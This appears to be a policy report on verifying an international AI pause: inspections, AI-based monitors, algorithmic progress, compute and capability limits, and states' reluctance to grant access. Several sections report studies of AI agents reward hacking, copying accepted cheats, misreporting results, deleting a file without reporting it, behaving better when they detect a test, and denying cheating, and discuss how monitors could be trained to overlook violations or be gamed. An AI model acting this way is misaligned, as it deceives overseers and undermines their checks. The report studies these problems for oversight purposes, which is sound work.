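For declared companies, Scher gives the highest priority to code review by AI. An AI system would screen all of a company's code, and perhaps its logs and documents. Companies would also register research plans in advance, which would make it harder to pass off a forbidden experiment as a misunderstanding. A cryptographically signed ledger of their code would give auditors a fixed record to check later. Human auditors could work in the companies full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

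Another check targets hidden groups that need more compute than they have. Such a group might develop a training method on a few secret chips and then want to use it on a large declared cluster. Monitors could catch the group by reviewing the training code on declared clusters for relevant methods that were not already known. They could not catch it this way if it also did the large training run in secret.

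Monitors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared work doesn't explain, which requires less access to the company's records. But nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given change in training will improve a model, so Scher would treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, since they could run both experiments and the AI systems that design them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best defense, and automated review would work best at declared companies. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. The paper surveys options and tests none of them.

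### Whole-Lab Inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They call this Whole-Lab Inspection and argue that it needs no new technology.

Inspectors would work on site, question employees and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data on how the company uses its chips. Choussat and Khoja note that companies already collect most of this. Companies log experiments to track compute, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate the work.

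This access would let governments enforce rules that no chip sensor could check. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most compute and find out whether they were capabilities research. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or stop agents from starting training runs. A treaty could also allow further training of existing models for some purposes, such as safety or medicine, because inspectors could see what the training data were meant to teach.

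The proposal is convincing for large projects inside declared companies. A big training run needs many chips and leaves traces in several sets of records, and hiding it from inspectors who can read all of those records would require many employees to cooperate. Choussat and Khoja don't estimate how many inspectors this would take, or how often they would miss violations or make false accusations. Their main precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Counting warheads is much easier than deciding whether an experiment is safety research or a step toward a more capable model, a judgment that can require an expert in the field.

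The inspectors would also see only the companies they were in. To rule out hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data. They think these would let the two countries count chips confidently, although smugglers have already moved large numbers of them into China. Chip tracking might still expose a large hidden training center, but it would do little to detect research that uses only eight chips.

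Amodo, which has a stake in the question because it builds verification equipment, argues that the two countries need such technology so that they don't have to trust each other naively. Inspectors could combine the two approaches by using network taps to see which jobs a data center had run, then asking for the code and research plan for each one. Any job without a matching record would be suspicious.

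### What AI systems would add

AI systems would let inspectors cover far more material. Suppose a company's staff and AI agents produce a billion words of code, logs and messages a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 inspectors. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search the records for possible violations. Using the company's agents would be convenient, but the company could have trained them to overlook violations.

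An AI system could also rank the documents it flags. If it read a million documents a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would receive 1,000 false alarms daily. A team with time to read only 50 flagged documents a day would depend on the ranking and might never read those ranked lower.

A forbidden project would probably produce many documents, and the system would need to recognize only one. With 200 documents and a 5% chance of recognizing each, it would almost certainly flag at least one if the chances were independent. They might not be independent, because the staff could describe the project as safety research in every document. If that description caused the system to miss one document, it would probably miss the others too.

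The third benefit is secrecy. The AI system could run in a data center that both sides had checked, such as the one *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes, and report only a verdict. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes using cryptography to prove that the agreed program ran on the right data. But such a proof doesn't establish that the system's judgment was right, or that the company handed over all its files.

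*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using AI systems to inspect research only if they are competent, trustworthy and able to withstand adversaries. Recent experiments give some evidence on each condition, but mostly from tasks other than inspecting research.

### The closest thing to a trial

No published trial appears to have had an AI system search a company's records for treaty violations while someone tried to deceive it. Software already sorts seismic signals for the test ban network and camera footage from nuclear plants, but neither job involves judging the purpose of research. The closest result comes from an experiment on cheating in which an AI system reviewed code.

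In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing a program that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected. In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read the submissions and decided whether to accept them. It approved one of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%. At 95% confidence, the true rate for such cheats could be as high as 2.7%.

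The reviewer did well even though it was the same model as the agents whose work it checked. But each submission was an answer to one short problem, and the rule was precise. A treaty monitor would have to find a few forbidden changes in millions of lines of code, under a rule that might depend on what the changes were for. The agents also weren't trying to get past this particular reviewer. Vaid does not report in the main text how often the reviewer rejected honest work.

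Vaid does report a false-alarm rate for a simpler tool, a program that flagged possible cheats for AI readers to confirm. In the first experiment, the readers confirmed 78% of the flags. After Vaid revised the program, the readers confirmed at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. Treaty monitors could improve their software in the same way only if they had enough confirmed violations to learn from.

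Audits of AI agents' activity logs can also produce very different results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 logs from 22 models attempting hacking exercises and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of successes under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of such exercises, had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so the differences between their results don't measure the reviewers' error rates. But a government would still have good reason to seek a second audit if the first reported a rate as low as 0.3%.

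### Guessing when the evidence is missing

A monitor needs to recognize when the records are insufficient to reach a verdict. A related benchmark, AA-Omniscience from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models know facts and whether they recognize gaps in their knowledge. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

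Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although only one model answered more questions correctly. A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers, because the rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all the questions.

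The benchmark tests a model's recall, whereas a monitor would have the company's files to consult, so these percentages don't translate directly into a monitor's error rate. The tendency to guess could still carry over. If a log was missing, a monitor might guess and clear a guilty company or accuse an innocent one, and the benchmark doesn't indicate which error would be more common. Inspectors could test for guessing by removing records from test cases and counting how often the monitor reported that it couldn't decide.

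### Monitors that cut corners

AI agents sometimes cheat to finish a task, a behavior known as reward hacking. An AI monitor might skim half the files and report that it had read them all, or declare a case closed just to complete its assignment. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

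Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer. Governments choosing a monitor would have to test for both faults, because a model that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

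A monitor that neglected 0.8% of its files at random would probably still find a project that had left hundreds of documents. But the rate may be higher in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs when placed in a situation that tempted it to. Adding a line to the instructions saying that this was a test of agents' behavior lowered the rate to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes this work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. If the effect is general, a model that recognizes tests will look more honest in them than it is in ordinary use.

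In Kouremetis's study, the toughest warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the 22 models cheated more. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. So inspectors who interviewed a company's AI agents, as they would its staff, could not rely on the answers.

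### Cheating that spreads

Vaid's main finding is that agents learn to cheat from one another. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even after the AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

The result applies most directly to the companies under inspection. If AI agents do much of their research, one agent that breaks a research limit and gets its work accepted could lead many others to do the same, without any manager ordering it. Monitors would then find a real violation by a company that had meant to comply.

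Monitors could have the same weakness if they worked as a team and read each other's verdicts, since one mistaken approval might become a precedent. This is only a possibility, because Vaid tested agents that wrote code. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Inspectors could therefore take the simple precaution of starting a new copy of the monitor for each case and keeping earlier verdicts out of its files.

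The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A ranking from one experiment may not hold in another, so monitors would need to be tested on the specific monitoring task.

### Who would build the monitor

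When two countries verify a treaty, they usually inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements. In agreements with more members, they did so about half the time, and otherwise relied on a body created by the treaty or an existing organization. Given this record, the United States and China would probably each want to send their own inspectors, and perhaps their own AI systems.

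Neither country would have much reason to trust a monitor that the other had built. The builder could train it to ignore files containing a certain phrase, or to hide company secrets in the wording of its reports. To address the first problem, each country could run its own monitor on the same files, in a facility that both had checked, and an alarm from either monitor would lead to human review. Limiting the reports to a few fixed answers would address the second.

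Two monitors that each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of innocent files will together catch 99% and wrongly flag about 2% if their errors are independent. They will catch only 95% if the second monitor also misses half of the violations that the first misses. Some overlap is likely, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating checks on several different kinds of trusted machines. This protects against tampering with one machine, but a model that misclassifies a file on one machine will usually misclassify it on the others.

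A monitor may also be easier to fool if it is similar to the company's own AI, because an AI agent hiding forbidden work might choose a disguise that would convince a model like itself. Vaid's reviewer did well against agents running the same model, so similarity doesn't make detection impossible, but the cheating in that test was easy to recognize. A successful hidden project would also have a better model than the monitors, which would be using models from before the pause, perhaps with minor updates.

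Each side would also want to study the monitor before letting it read its companies' files, which would give a cheater a copy to practice on. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, people tried to trick AI models into breaking their rules. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A government could privately test many ways to disguise banned research and use only one that worked. Keeping the monitor's final settings secret, or choosing at random from several monitors just before each inspection, would make this harder.

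### What human reviewers could catch

An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends using AI under the Biological Weapons Convention to help analysts sort and interpret information, but never to decide whether a state has complied. The same rule could apply to an AI pause, with people investigating each alarm before anyone made an accusation.

Human reviewers can also be wrong about alarms. When Fable 5.2 appeared almost never to cheat, peralice skimmed the few runs that an automated grader had flagged and at first took them for grader errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Inspectors should therefore check the code and experiment logs directly rather than rely on an AI agent's account of them.

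Investigating alarms also doesn't catch violations that the AI missed. Vaid's readers checked a random 10% of the submissions that the software had not flagged, and treaty inspectors could take a similar sample. If they read 3,000 unflagged documents and found no violation, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. But among 10 million documents, almost 10,000 could still contain violations, more than a secret project would need to produce.

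Planting fake violations would be a more efficient test, because inspectors would know how many the monitor should find. As with current sensors, the test would have to include disguised violations. The fakes would also have to look like real company files, because a model that detected the test might check them more carefully than other files.

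## How long a compute limit stays meaningful: evidence on algorithmic progress

Research that inspectors miss would weaken a pause by reducing the compute needed to build a given AI model. A limit in FLOP would then allow more capable models every year, even if everyone obeyed it. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques. The slower the progress, the longer a treaty limit stays useful, but the speed is uncertain. Published estimates imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2 to 60 each year.

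### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks, so the researchers first built a single capability scale from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

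To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability, F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models. Within each generation, the developer had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln(F) lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. That means dividing the compute by e^1.77, which is about six.

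The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a 4-fold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods for their time, whatever their size, which gave a central estimate of a 9-fold yearly gain and a range of 3 to 40. This estimate may be the better guide to a hidden project, which would have little compute and would want the most efficient methods available.

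The equation assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, which may be wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) fits this pattern. Patel and Han combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. But the experiment left out secret methods and everything after the first stage of training, so small scale is not the only possible explanation for the slow rate.

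At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold for 2023–2025, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of 2012–2023. It follows the models that reached each capability level with the least compute and includes later stages of training. The result could be too high if developers tuned the newer models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

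### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Days earlier, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Sacks, a former White House adviser, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

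A reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more compute. Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures.

Even so, the disclosure matters for monitors who infer capability from compute. A hidden site might have 22,000 H100 chips, about 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At half their rated speed, the chips would need almost three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so monitors who believed Sacks's figure might dismiss the site as too small to build a frontier model. The same chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. To build a frontier model with that much compute, the project would still need Anthropic's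 methods or equally good ones, which it might have to steal.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. That number is the threshold for the strictest oversight under laws in California and New York, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's essay. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Counting a country's chips could therefore remain useful even after the size of its largest training run is no longer very informative.

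### When a 10^24 limit stops working

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, it will be 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, after two years. It will fall below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years. From then on, a developer could train such a model without exceeding the limit.

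Some capabilities may already have passed this point. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, an equally capable model would need less than 10^24 FLOP about nine months later.

The date depends on the speed of progress and on the starting cost, which Kaplan's disclosure suggests could be well below 10^26 for some frontier models:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to pass 10^24, starting from 10^26 | Time to pass 10^24, starting from 10^25 |
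|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 15 years | 8 years |
| 1.9-fold | 7 years | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 7 months |

Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers could no longer run the large experiments that show which ideas work at scale. The top row is based on Larsen's best guess for a project with a tenth of the compute, under which a sixfold gain takes six years instead of one. Larsen's full range would put the date between 9 and 21 years away. Larsen made the guess for different circumstances, but it shows how much a treaty could gain by restricting experiments as well as large training runs.

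The slowdown could be smaller if AI systems did the research, since running them would count as permitted inference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not held it back. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still limit progress later.

Progress can also arrive in bursts. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the testing organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had struggled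 to train larger models for two years, then applied all the research from that period at once and used spare compute. If that is right, a developer could do the same after a pause, or secretly during one, with ideas it already had when the pause began.

### Capability gained from inference

A limit on training also leaves out some of the compute that makes AI more capable, such as the compute used for longer reasoning. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses at least 100 times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and may solve harder problems without a change to its weights. Monitors could cap the length of each answer, but operators could get around the cap by feeding one answer into the next request. The cap would also interfere with many permitted uses.

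Generating training data has a more lasting effect. Suppose an existing model uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. This takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit, but all of it is inference. A developer could then train a new model with 10 billion weights on that text for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, below the limit. Including the inference, the smaller model would have benefited from more than four times the compute used in its training run.

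Ho and colleagues excluded models that developers had trained to imitate stronger ones, because the compute for the final run leaves out other compute that went into them. Monitors who counted only the final run would miss the same compute. A treaty could add the compute used to generate the training data to the total, but monitors would then have to trace which of the answers generated in a data center ended up in a training set. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods offers some protection, because it could exclude training on such data in any run above 10^22 FLOP.

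Kaplan compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining loss was almost identical. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled form of the measure by Ho and colleagues, the models scored 127, 142.5 and 149, so most of the improvement came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which takes place at that stage, combines inference and training. An operator could hide the inference part, in which the model generates answers, among ordinary inference.

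### Lowering the limit over time

The most direct response is to lower the FLOP limit as methods improve. Anthropic has proposed this for regulation, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the old one. IT之家 reports that Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors and considers that reasonable. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers.

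The main burden on a pause would be having to monitor much smaller computing clusters. If algorithmic progress were sixfold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^22 within two years to stay 100 times below the compute needed to match today's frontier models. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips would need four years to reach the original limit but only six weeks to reach the new one. To make a cheater wait four years again, the treaty would have to require monitoring of any machine with even one H100. Inspectors would then have to monitor university laboratories and small businesses, whose ordinary work would cause more false alarms.

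Governments could not safely fix the schedule in advance, either. Over three years, threefold annual progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 27, and 16-fold annual progress reduces it by a factor of about 4,100. A technical body could instead adjust the limit as evidence came in. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. However, it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The method also needs a steady supply of new models to test, and a pause would cut off that supply just as hidden research became the main concern.

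### Restricting the research itself

If a treaty slowed algorithmic progress, governments would not have to lower the compute limit as quickly. But a ban on research would require intrusive inspection of code, plans and experiments. A less demanding version would restrict the compute that companies use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its work and disclose how much compute goes to serving customers, safety research and improving its AI. Independent auditors would check the records, and a cap would limit the compute used to improve AI.

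Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not be robust enough if companies tried to evade it. They argue additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. At half speed, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^26 in 39 days. Such an error might be tolerable in an agreement to slow down, but not in a strict pause.

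Auditors would also need a workable definition of forbidden research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful AI research through. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes auditing easier, but auditors could miss the small experiments behind many new methods. If Patel and Han are right about the importance of data, auditors would also have to examine work on datasets, which may look like routine text filtering.

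### Limiting capability instead of compute

Governments could instead prohibit models above a certain level of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure. A lower loss means the model predicts text better, whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods. Monitors could also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they might stop a project before it has a finished model.

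There would be little time to agree on a limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that AI will gain further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The company's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate of decline, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months.

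Loss has a serious weakness as a limit because it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the ECI, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked the less capable model first. Kaplan adds that developers might respond by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe. In Anthropic's tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, but this evidence is preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

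Developers could also make their loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, although it could still be very capable. They expect auditors to notice such a crude trick, but auditors would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones, and might have to train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Davidmanheim notes that companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their per-token figures are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this with a shared test.

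Kaplan prefers to test finished models with a broad measure such as the ECI, alongside tests of whether they can evade monitoring and estimates of how much they speed up AI research. Companies would have less reason to cheat on the ECI, because a model that performs worse is harder to sell. But a government hiding a model from treaty inspectors would not be trying to sell it, and could train it to fail the test. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

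Testing would require access to unreleased models. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Inspectors who tested only public models would have missed this difference. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, so a limit on capability would still depend on finding hidden chips. They could use capability tests for declared models and keep a low FLOP limit for everyone else.

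### Planning for a temporary pause

Governments could also accept that the limit will lose its value and agree on a date to replace it. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. They propose using that year to negotiate a more durable agreement.

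A short pause needs less monitoring of research because algorithms have less time to improve before it ends. It could still leave developers with a large stock of unused ideas. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year for two years, they could restart with methods 36 times as efficient. If their compute also doubled every six months, they would have 16 times as much, and a new training run could be equivalent to a pre-pause run scaled up almost 600 times. Someone could also steal the unused ideas and apply them before the pause ended.

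Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay can still be worthwhile if the extra time matters more than the faster progress afterward. Governments could also raise the limits gradually instead of lifting them all at once, although inspectors would then have to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

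## What states and companies would accept: secrecy, sovereignty and surveillance

Apart from satellites and espionage, most methods of checking a pause require the inspected side to grant access. Governments have often refused this kind of access to their weapons, even when a verified limit would have saved both sides money.

### Why inspections can endanger an honest state

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom reach one because of the access inspectors would need. Enough access could remove the fear of cheating, but it would also reveal information that would help the inspecting side in a war or an arms race.

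In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving aside how much the states discount the future, the first state will comply if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k,

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is what the cheater loses if the deal ends, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The chance of detection must then be at least 37.5%. If spies and satellites provide only 20%, the two sides need inspections.

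But access also has an upper limit, because inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or racing than by keeping the deal. If the inspected state becomes too vulnerable once detection reaches 60%, any level between the 37.5% minimum and 60% will work. If it becomes too vulnerable at 30%, no agreement is possible, even if neither side intends to cheat. Without this danger, the states in the model could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman say would make deals harder to sustain.

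The first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. The same office had hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to question its staff. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion. A refusal to admit inspectors to a data center would be just as hard to interpret, because the operator might be protecting intelligence work.

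Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could monitor them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

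During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 had narrower inspections. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

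Coe and Vaynman attribute almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries to arms races in these three settings. They chose the cases themselves, so the evidence shows that the problem can block agreements in very different circumstances, but not how often it does. Other scholars blame domestic politics for failed agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block a deal because the inspections that would satisfy those opponents are usually too dangerous for the other side.

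### Daley's feedback loop

How badly this problem would affect an AI pause depends on what else is in the data centers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Drawing on their work, Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to recognize, with biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Data centers are somewhere in between, because the buildings are conspicuous but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and soldiers.

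Better monitoring technology may let inspectors learn more from less access, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that it can also make agreement harder, because what inspectors learn may give the other side a military advantage. Daley applies this argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. An AI system that searched the compliance data for undeclared runs could also infer how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. It could combine the data with satellite images, hiring records and publications. States would also have to worry about what future AI systems might infer from stored monitoring data.

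Fear of spying could set off a feedback loop. A state that worries about what others could infer from its monitoring data shares less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds up the loop because it helps monitors find violations, helps cheaters hide them, and helps both sides extract secrets.

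Daley's article makes an argument but does not measure how much monitors would learn. It also assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises. A leading country that expected a permanent advantage from winning the race might refuse even harmless monitoring.

Daley mainly recommends "filterability", which means separating the proof of compliance from all other information and letting the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and shared. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work for large data centers against a hostile government.

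### Espionage and trade secrets

Companies fear losing their model weights and training methods, while governments also fear exposing military work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls concerns about sharing general technical information manageable, because most leading companies in both countries probably already know it. That reasoning might apply to industry-wide figures on compute and data, but not to weights or a company's unpublished methods.

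The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield unrelated secrets. The sensor used at a missile factory under the 1987 INF Treaty is a good precedent, but missiles differ in size and shape, so a simple sensor could tell the banned type from the others. Forbidden training may use the same chips, code and data formats as permitted work, and the host can train a model in any part of a data center that it can put off-limits.

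Network taps that send monitors fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself would protect model weights well. If monitors received 10,000 pass-or-fail results a day, each carrying one bit, a spy who controlled every result would still need more than two million years to steal a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Other secrets are much smaller, and a single bit could reveal whether a data center does military work. The number of fingerprints per hour could also show when a laboratory was unusually busy. Monitors could hide some of this by reporting at fixed intervals and adding dummy records.

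The monitors would still need to examine some of the original data. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes doing this in a data center that both sides have checked. Each side would have to trust the building, chips and software, and ensure that the other could not secretly change them after the inspection. A company might accept this for ordinary customer traffic, but an intelligence agency would be much less likely to hand over its files.

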